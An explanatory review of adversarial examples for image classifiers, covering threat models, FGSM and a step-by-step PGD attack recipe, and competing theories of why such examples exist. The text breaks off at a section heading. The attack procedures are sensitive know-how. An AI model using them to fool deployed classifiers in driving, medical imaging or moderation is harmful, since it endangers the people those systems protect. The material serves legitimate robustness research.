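# Adversarial Examples: Why They Exist, What They Share, How They Are Measured and How Reliably They Work

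## What adversarial examples are and how surveys describe them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine learning model misclassifies it, while people still classify it correctly. Researchers call the change a perturbation. Most of the work concerns images, where the perturbation is usually a small adjustment to many pixel values, but attackers have also targeted text, audio and video models and malware detectors. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies adversarial examples as evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the input to a trained model without changing the model. Poisoning attacks tamper with the training data or the model itself. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

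Adversarial examples attract interest partly because they put practical uses of models at risk. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists driving, medical imaging, fraud detection and content moderation among these uses. The other reason is that adversarial examples are puzzling, since a model can be right on nearly all ordinary test images and still fail on an altered copy that no person could tell from the original.

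### A classifier and its boundary

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and outputs a probability for each possible class. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer.

The loss measures how badly that output fits the correct label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's parameters (its internal weights). To do this it uses the gradient, a list of slopes, one per parameter, that give how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The same calculation works on the input, and most attacks rely on it. With the parameters fixed, the slope of the loss with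 respect to each pixel gives the direction in which to change that pixel slightly to increase the loss.

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in the popular CIFAR-10 dataset, is a point in 3,072 dimensions. The model divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the predicted class changes. An adversarial example is very close to a correctly classified image but on the other side of that boundary.

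Three norms are commonly used to measure how near an adversarial example is to the original image. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the ordinary length of the perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The same perturbation can be small in one norm and large in another. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 of the pixel range gives an L-infinity size of only about 0.03, but an L2 size of about 1.7 and the largest possible L0 size.

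An experimenter picks a norm and a budget, written $\epsilon$ (epsilon), which is the largest perturbation that the test allows. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, and with $f$ standing for the model's answer, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an L-infinity budget of 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR-10. The budget is only a proxy for the requirement that people still see the right class. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) notes that a definition limiting the size of the change leaves out some recognised attacks, such as a conspicuous printed patch stuck on an object. It adds a wider definition that includes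 any image people would accept as a clean image of its class.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attacker wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers know this much, but white-box attacks are studied mainly because, as NIST explains, they test a system against a worst-case attacker. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see at most the model's outputs. Gray-box attacks are in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters.

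A black-box attacker can send the victim model many queries and estimate the gradient from its outputs, or build an adversarial example on a source model the attacker controls and then use it against the victim model. A method by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues combines the two approaches. The attacker generates inputs, labels them by querying the victim model, trains a substitute model on those labels, builds adversarial examples on the substitute, and uses them against the victim.

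These labels are disputed. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, move query attacks into the gray-box category because they count the victim model's replies as a form of knowledge. Akhtar and colleagues object that experiments on transfer attacks usually take both the source and the victim from models trained on ImageNet, a large public photograph collection, so the supposedly ignorant attacker in fact knows the victim's training data.

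The two main kinds of attack goal are untargeted and targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so the attacker increases the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack is harder and has to make the model predict one particular wrong class, so the attacker reduces the loss for that class.

### Origins

The idea of an opponent who adapts to a learning system is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) traces it to 2005, when Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described an adversary who attacks a classifier while minimising a cost function, and gave an algorithm for reverse engineering linear classifiers. In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues published *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, which studied attacks that alter the input to an already trained model. Such attacks remain the field's focus.

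Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in a paper first posted the same year. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. In one case, a faint perturbation made AlexNet, the network whose results had set off the deep learning boom a year earlier, label a dog an "ostrich". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) highlighted other findings from that paper. The same adversarial example often misled models with different architectures or models trained on different parts of the data. Simple shallow classifiers were also vulnerable, which made it hard to attribute the problem to depth. Training on adversarial examples seemed to help a little, but searching for them was too slow to make much of this training practical.

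### FGSM and PGD, step by step

Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single gradient is enough. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the formula

$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x J$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, giving +1 where raising the pixel raises the loss and −1 where lowering it does.

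The field's standard illustration comes from Goodfellow and colleagues. GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed the gradient of the loss in one backward pass, took the signs, multiplied them by 0.007 and added the result to the photograph. A step of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file. GoogLeNet then classified the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees the same panda. The loss rose from about 0.55 to at least 4.96, because at most 0.7% of the probability remained for the panda.

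The reason for taking signs is a short piece of algebra. Close to $x$ the loss behaves roughly like a straight line, so that

$$J(x+\delta)\approx J(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla_x J ,$$

where the dot means multiplying each pixel's change by its slope and adding up the products. If no pixel may move by more than $\epsilon$, the sum is largest when every pixel uses its full allowance in the direction of its own slope. The loss then rises by $\epsilon$ times the total size of all the slopes. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, this is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the budget.

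For a deep network it is an approximation, because the slopes change along the way and one long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues put forward in 2017 as a test of robustness, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. (The attacker climbs the loss here. The name comes from the mirror-image procedure that lowers it.) The update is

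$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big),$$

with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection that keeps the image within the budget. In practice an attacker does the following.

1. Start from the original image plus a little random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction of its sign.
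4. Set any pixel that has strayed further than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times, then start again from fresh noise and keep the most damaging result.

Suppose the budget is 8 levels out of 255 and the step is 2. A pixel that starts at 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it is at 107 and the next step would take it to 109, the projection returns it to 108.

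Attacks that take many steps succeed much more often than those that take one. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Zhang and Li misled the Inception V3 network with 74.6% of their one-step FGSM examples and 99.1% of those from an earlier many-step method, which starts from the clean image and adds no random noise. Madry and colleagues argued that PGD with random restarts comes close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats it as the standard reference attack for L-infinity budgets.

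### The account in Zhang and Li's survey

Jiliang Zhang and Chen Li, of Hunan University, posted their survey in 2018 and published it in an IEEE journal in 2019. It briefly summarises the subject at that time, favouring one cause of adversarial examples and listing three characteristics and five metrics.

They say there are "no well-recognized explanations" for why adversarial examples exist, then go through the candidates. They think overfitting, meaning too close a fit to the training data, is unlikely because Goodfellow and colleagues had found that the usual remedies for it did little against adversarial examples. They also think extreme nonlinearity is unlikely, because linear models are vulnerable too. The remaining candidate is linear behaviour in a space of many dimensions, where changes too small to matter individually add up. They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has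 ten inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1. The original input scores −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for class 1. Moving every input by 0.5 in the direction of its weight adds 5 to the score, raising it to 2 and the probability to 88%.

The arithmetic is right and refutes the claim that only nonlinear models can fail in this way, but it proves less about deep networks. A shift of 0.5 is also not small for inputs with magnitudes from 1 to 5. The illustration works for images only because they have thousands of inputs, so small changes to each can add up to a large effect. Zhang and Li write only that linearity "may be the cause", and later experiments cast more doubt on the idea.

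The first characteristic is transferability, which means that adversarial examples built on one model also fool others that do the same task. In the survey's own measurements, they fooled the other models less often than the original, although the survey claims they do so "with a similar probability". FGSM examples built on Inception V3 fooled it 74.6% of the time and four other networks between 51.5% and 66.8% of the time, a moderate drop. For the many-step method, the rate fell from 99.1% to between 33.7% and 46.7%. The FGSM perturbations were also about 1.7 times as large on average, so comparing the two methods is not fair. Targeted examples hardly transferred, with rates of 0.5% or less.

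The second is a regularization effect. Regularization keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Adversarial training, in which a model is trained on correctly labelled adversarial examples made against it, can have this effect. Zhang and Li thought it required too much computation to be popular for regularization and expected most people to stay with less demanding methods. As a defence, however, Salvatore and colleagues call it the dominant framework.

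The third is adversarial instability, which means that an adversarial example tends to lose its effect when someone moves or rotates it or changes the lighting. This property helps the defender, at least when the attacker's input has to reach the model through a camera.

The five metrics are as follows.

| Metric | How Zhang and Li define it |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Share of attempted adversarial examples that produce the wrong answer the attacker wanted |
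| Robustness | Smallest L2 perturbation that changes the model's answer, averaged over inputs |
| Transferability | Share of examples built on a source model that also fool a victim model |
| Perturbation | L2 distance between the original and the altered input |
| Perceptual similarity | A score (PASS) that aligns the two images, then compares their brightness, contrast and structure |

A larger perturbation raises the success rate and the transfer rate but is easier to see, so a figure for one metric is hard to interpret without the others. By definition, a high perceptual score means that the original and perturbed images look alike, yet Zhang and Li, when comparing attacks, read a high score as a sign that people will notice the change.

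The survey closes with open problems. According to the survey, attackers have no general method. Each technique does well on only some metrics, and defenders can prepare for it, for example by hiding the gradients that a gradient-based attack needs. Attackers also struggle to control the size of the perturbation, since one that is too small fails and one that is too large is easy to notice. Their examples may also not work in the physical world, where a picture that fools a classifier at one distance and angle may fail at another.

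Many defences are tied to a particular architecture or set of parameters, so protecting another model means modifying and retraining it, while a black-box attacker does not need those details. Defences also generalise weakly. Adversarial training and detectors (separate programs that try to flag altered inputs) learn from particular adversarial examples, and how well they protect a model varies a good deal when the examples come from a different attack.

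The three research directions that Zhang and Li then propose all concern attacks. They want adversarial examples that transfer at higher rates, ways to construct them without perturbing the target image, and mathematical models of physical changes such as rotation and brightness, so that the examples still work outside the computer. They offer less on defense, although earlier in the survey they suggest further work on defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first to smooth its responses. In the same passage, they report that attackers had already beaten this technique.

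### Whether the surveys agree on a cause

Three years later, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed a much larger literature and did not settle on linearity or any other explanation. They write that many hypotheses fail to generalise, that the rest often conflict, and that "it can be argued" that there is still no consensus. The published findings do disagree. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin constructed classes of images on which linear classifiers do not suffer from adversarial examples, which counts against linearity as a general cause, but later work found new evidence for it. Researchers have found adversarial examples on the data manifold, the thin region of image space that natural images occupy, although a popular hypothesis is that they lie off it. Some studies report that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict, and others that they improve together.

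Later surveys also treat the cause as unsettled. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it "remains an open question". They also note that people still use and improve FGSM although the explanation behind it is in doubt, so an attack can work well even if the theory that inspired it is false. Xu, Lu and Wang (2025) report in *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* that researchers have not reached a consensus. They set out four hypotheses and call some of them controversial. Their list leaves out sensitivity to high-frequency signals (roughly, the fine texture of an image), which Zhang and colleagues include.

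The plainest statement from 2026 is in a research paper by Salvatore and colleagues, who wrote in March that the field had reached no consensus on why adversarial examples exist and had found no strong universal defence. They were proposing their own explanation, so they had some interest in calling the question open, but the surveys reach the same verdict. Two other papers are consistent with it. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists boundary geometry, non-robust features and linearity, then investigates a further candidate. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an overview, says that high dimensionality, linearity and reliance on chance regularities in the data contribute together, so it does not show agreement on a single main cause.

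Researchers are still considering five explanations. In the linear view, networks respond to their inputs in nearly straight lines, so thousands of tiny changes add up. The geometric view attributes adversarial examples to high-dimensional space, where errors can lie close to almost every point; the proposal by Salvatore and colleagues is one version of this view. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that models rely on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes them to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. The fifth explanation is that robust models may exist, but finding them takes more data, larger networks or more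 computation than ordinary training uses.

The sharpest disagreement among these explanations is over whether a perturbation carries real information about the wrong class or only exploits a quirk of the model. The answer affects whether people might be slightly susceptible to the same perturbations, why one example fools different models, and whether training can remove the weakness with acceptable trade-offs. There may also be no single explanation that covers every case. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that manipulate non-robust features from those that do not, which it calls adversarial bugs.

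## First view: models respond almost linearly in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. The output of a linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs, so thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large change in the output. At the time, most speculation was about overfitting or extreme nonlinearity.

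### The two earlier explanations

Overfitting seems a poor explanation for adversarial examples. It would make them quirks of individual models, so combining several models should remove most of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by combining twelve networks, trained from different random starting points on MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The combined classifier misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples built against the whole group and 87.9% of those built against a single member. Dropout, a regularization method that switches off random parts of a network during training, gave little protection either. Overfitting also doesn't explain why models trained on different images often give an adversarial example the same wrong label.

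Szegedy and colleagues suggested the nonlinear explanation, in which adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets of image space. The pockets would be so rare that a test image almost never falls into one, yet so densely scattered that every image has one nearby. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number although a number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn the analogy into a classifier that correctly labels irrational numbers as positive or negative but gives rational numbers the opposite label. It would pass any random test and still have an error next to every number. They point out that the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

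A linear model has a flat decision boundary with no room for pockets, so its failures count against the pocket explanation. Logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary MNIST digits. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 of the pixel range raised that to 99%, although people can still read the digits. Goodfellow and colleagues also varied the size of the step along the FGSM direction for a deep network. The scores for the ten digits changed in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of step sizes. If the space were full of tiny pockets, the wrong answers should have appeared and disappeared as the step size changed.

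### Many small changes add up

Suppose a linear model has $n$ inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. Its score is

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i .$$

Adding a perturbation $\eta_i$ to each input changes the score by $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. As with FGSM, the largest shift within a budget of $\epsilon$ comes from moving every input by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight, so that $\eta_i=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w_i)$. That shift is

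$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n ,$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many inputs there are, while the shift grows with $n$.

The ten-input example from Zhang and Li follows this rule with $\epsilon=0.5$.

| Input | Weight | Original value | Altered value | Original product | Altered product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
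| 1 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | −2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 | −2 | −1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −4 | −3.5 |
| 9 | −1 | 5 | 4.5 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Score** | | | | **−3** | **2** |

Every product rises by 0.5, so the score rises by 5. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts the score into the probability of class 1, which rises from about 5% to about 88%.

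With 1,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a change of only 0.005 per input would produce the same shift of 5. Random changes of that size would mostly cancel, typically moving the score up or down by about 0.16. This is why a network can tolerate random noise but fail on an equally faint perturbation whose signs match those of its weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", or hiding a message by accident, because the model responds to the faint signal that lines up with its weights rather than to the picture.

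They extend the argument to deep networks because engineers build these to be nearly linear, which makes them easier to train. A common building block, the ReLU, passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so a ReLU network is made of linear pieces. For comparison, they tested a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to learned reference points. FGSM gave it an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network in the same test. However, radial basis function networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that could resist perturbations did badly even on their training data.

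Adversarial examples are not inevitable under the linear view, because a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent a function that stays flat around each training image and still separates the classes, which a linear model cannot do. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

### The boundary tilting objection

Tanay and Griffin object that the shift matters only relative to the model's original score, which is also a sum over all the inputs. A hundred copies of the ten inputs above give an original score of −300, so a shift of 5 no longer changes the answer. The attacker still needs to change each input by almost a third of a unit, as with ten inputs.

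They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both work out to about 0.16 per pixel, so the classifier was no easier to fool with fifty times as many dimensions.

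Linearity is not sufficient to produce adversarial examples either. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of 100 by 100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on these images has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples, because it learned to ignore the noise and weight the right half evenly. An attacker who follows its gradient from an image in the black class first turns the right half grey, at which point a person would also be undecided, and then white, at which point the image does belong to the other class.

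Their alternative starts from the observation that images vary a great deal in some directions of image space and hardly at all in others. For example, data might have two coordinates, where the first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is always 0. A classifier that uses the score $x_1$ is always right, and an attacker has to move a point by 1 to reach its boundary. The score $x_1+100x_2$ gives the same answers on all the data, but a change of just over 0.01 in $x_2$ flips the answer, because the boundary is now tilted almost parallel to the line the data lie on. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the variance in the second direction is a millionth of that in the first, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of normally distributed data, so ordinary accuracy would barely change.

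They attribute the tilt of the boundary to overfitting. On MNIST, they compared the SVM's boundary with that of a classifier that picks the class with the nearer average image. As they weakened the SVM's regularization, the angle between the two boundaries grew from about 4 to 83 degrees. The perturbations became smaller and began to look like noise, as they do for deep networks, while the error on new digits first fell and then rose.

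This revives overfitting as an explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues had rejected because regularization such as dropout did not help. Tanay and Griffin reply that regularization helps only if it acts on the pixels themselves. After they rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, a regularized SVM classified new digits more accurately than before, with an error rate of 1.5%, but a perturbation of length around $10^{-18}$ could fool it. So dropout's failure does not rule out overfitting. However, their mathematical analysis of tilting covers only linear classifiers, and they offer the extension to deep networks as a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* conjectured in 2019 that adversarial training removes the tilt.

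### Gradients that grow with image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, revive the linear view with a correction. The estimate $\epsilon m n$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the weights stay the same size. In practice engineers start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs, so that signals keep a steady size from layer to layer. With $d$ inputs a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt d$, and the largest shift becomes

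$$\epsilon\cdot d\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=\epsilon\sqrt d .$$

The original score is a sum of $d$ terms of random sign and stays roughly constant as $d$ grows. The shift therefore grows relative to the score before training, which answers Tanay and Griffin's first objection for untrained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the total slope of the loss over all pixels grows as $\sqrt d$ in a wide range of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. They assume that the weights average zero, have the usual starting variance and are independent between layers, and that, whatever the weights, each ReLU layer blocks half its inputs.

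Training breaks these assumptions, so they also ran experiments. They trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, with separate networks for each size. The largest images have 64 times as many inputs as the originals, so the theory predicts a total slope eight times as large. After ordinary training, the slopes grew in line with $\sqrt d$ and the networks became easier to fool, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Stronger adversarial training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall.

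Tanay and Griffin had also enlarged images and seen no growth. Regularization may explain the difference. The weights of a linear model are its gradient, so a penalty on large weights limits the gradient directly. Their SVM had a stronger penalty than the one that gave the best accuracy.

### Proofs for random networks

Other theorists study untrained networks with random weights. Each network outputs one number, and its sign is the predicted class. Inputs have no correct class, so an adversarial example is a nearby input that gives an output with the opposite sign.

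Daniely and Schacham (2020) gave the first proof, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs $x$, a perturbation of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$ flips the sign of the output, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt d$ is about 1.8%. The proof covers attacks that take many small gradient steps.

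Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough for networks with a single hidden layer and random weights. If the input is scaled to length $\sqrt d$, then with high probability the output and the length of the gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes over distances much shorter than $\sqrt d$. The function is therefore nearly linear in that neighbourhood, and a step of constant length, which is tiny compared with the input, carries the output past zero. Bubeck and colleagues see the result as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow's hypothesis.

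In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021), Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the proof to any fixed number of layers, provided the layers do not differ too much in width. Montanari and Wu dropped the width condition in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022). The result still needs some limit on depth, because Bartlett and colleagues also showed that a random ReLU network with enough layers gives almost the same output for every input, so changing the input does not change the classification.

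Convolutional networks took longer to analyze, because their filters reuse the same weights across the image. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional networks of any fixed depth have adversarial examples, whatever their width. The result gives the linear view only limited support, because the proof uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space, and gives no method for finding the perturbation. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a single gradient step finds an adversarial example at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, essentially the shortest possible. Their proof requires a fixed depth, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, and smooth activation functions, so it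 does not cover the standard ReLU.

### From random networks to trained ones

The gradient-based proofs depend on the output being small compared with the slope times the input's length. In a random network, the output is small because the weights are unrelated to the image, so most contributions cancel. Training adjusts the weights until the contributions add up in favour of the right class, which is the situation Tanay and Griffin had in mind. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and fail for the same reason as random ones.

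Some evidence suggests that the results carry over to trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 test images, they found an adversarial example only a few units away. Daniely cites proofs that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much steeper slopes on test images than on training images, and suggest that a network may behave more as it did before training when it is away from its training data.

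*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested linearity directly and reports that the path from an image to its FGSM example crosses many of a trained network's linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. This rules out the literal claim that both images lie on one piece. It is weaker evidence against approximate linearity, because a path can cross many pieces whose slopes barely differ, and the proofs for ReLU networks allow for this.

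The success of many-step attacks is a stronger objection to the linear view, since recomputing the gradient would not help an attacker if the slopes stayed constant. Bubeck and colleagues themselves note that networks trained on FGSM examples can resist single-step attacks and still fail against attacks with several steps. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* also cites evidence that networks are linear only locally.

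Adversarial training is also hard to reconcile with the view that linearity causes vulnerability. That view predicts that robust networks are less linear, but *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) cites an observation that adversarial training can make networks more linear. The size of the slopes may explain this. A linear function with gentle slopes is robust, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that for small perturbation budgets, adversarial training is approximately equivalent to penalizing steep slopes. On this interpretation, steep slopes cause the vulnerability, and near-linearity explains why an attacker can often exploit it with a single gradient.

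## Second view: errors lie close to everything in high-dimensional space

The linear view explains adversarial examples by how a network responds to its inputs. Other researchers start from the geometry of the input space, arguing that when inputs have thousands of dimensions, even very rare errors can lie close to almost every point, whatever the model's internal structure.

### Concentration of measure

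The argument rests on a property of high-dimensional shapes called concentration of measure. Suppose a region consists of half the surface of a sphere of radius 1, plus every point on the surface within 0.1 of that half. In three dimensions, this region covers about 55% of the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it leaves out less than one seven-millionth of the surface.

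This happens because the squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical one is about $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018, in size, so hardly any point is as far as 0.1 from the equator, whichever direction counts as north.

Suppose that a classifier's errors fill some region of the sphere. An attacker who can move an input by up to $\epsilon$ can reach an error from any point within $\epsilon$ of that region. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, among regions of equal area, a round cap has the least area within $\epsilon$ of it. In high dimensions, even a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches nearly to the equator, so most points are close to it, and at least as many are close to an error region of any other shape with the same area.

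### The two-sphere experiment

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), tested this on an artificial task. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, a point lies on. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that kept each point on its own sphere, so that its correct class could not change. The errors it found were on average 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

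They also proved a limit that holds for any model. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of dimensions and $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. For an error rate of 1% that number is 2.33, which gives a distance of about 0.10 in 500 dimensions. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the distances came close to this limit.

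The theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable, because it applies only to models that make errors. One of the three architectures has an ellipsoidal decision boundary and makes no errors if all 500 of its coefficients fall within a certain range. With unlimited training data, it found such a solution and had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, most of the coefficients were out of range, but their effects cancelled on typical points and the error rate was too low to measure by sampling. An attacker could still find the rare points where the effects did not cancel. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that, according to the paper's analysis, can be trained on a modest amount of data to classify the spheres almost perfectly, even under attack.

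### Errors in random noise

Such theorems are hard to apply to natural images because nobody knows the exact distribution of those images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) avoided this problem in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* by studying noisy copies of a single image. The distribution of these copies is known because the experimenter chooses the noise.

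An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If we add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each value, and the decision boundary is flat, only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary determines whether a noisy copy crosses it. That component is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, so it exceeds $2.33s$ in 1% of cases. If the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, the boundary is therefore $2.33s$ from the clean photograph. The whole noise vector has a typical length of $s\sqrt{150528}$, or about $388s$, so an attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a perturbation about 167 times shorter than the noise.

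| Dimensions | Distance to the nearest error | Typical length of the noise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.33s | 1.7s | 0.7 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 2.33s | 55s | 24 |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 2.33s | 388s | 167 |

The distance to the boundary is the same in every row. The noise gets longer as the dimension grows, but nearly all of it points in directions that don't bring the input closer to the boundary.

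The formula assumes a flat decision boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues checked it on trained networks. For test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise scale that gives a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction. The largest departure was in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where errors were farther away than predicted.

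The paper also gives a result for noisy images that needs no assumption about the boundary. If 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within $2.33s$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. The median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat. The five networks tested were already near this limit, so they could not become much more robust around noisy images without making fewer errors in noise.

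If adversarial examples and errors in noise reflect the same weakness, reducing one should reduce the other, and mostly it did. Adversarial training reduced errors in noise, and training on noisy images moderately improved adversarial robustness. Several published defences that attackers had already broken did not reduce errors in noise. One exception was an adversarially trained MNIST network that resisted small perturbations but handled noise no better. Ford and colleagues attributed this to its decision boundary being far from flat. The link also doesn't extend to every kind of image corruption. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy from about 85% to 55% under the most severe contrast change.

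This work makes the small size of adversarial perturbations much less surprising. Part of the original puzzle remains, though, because the work doesn't explain why networks make more errors on noisy inputs than people do.

### Bounds that cover every classifier

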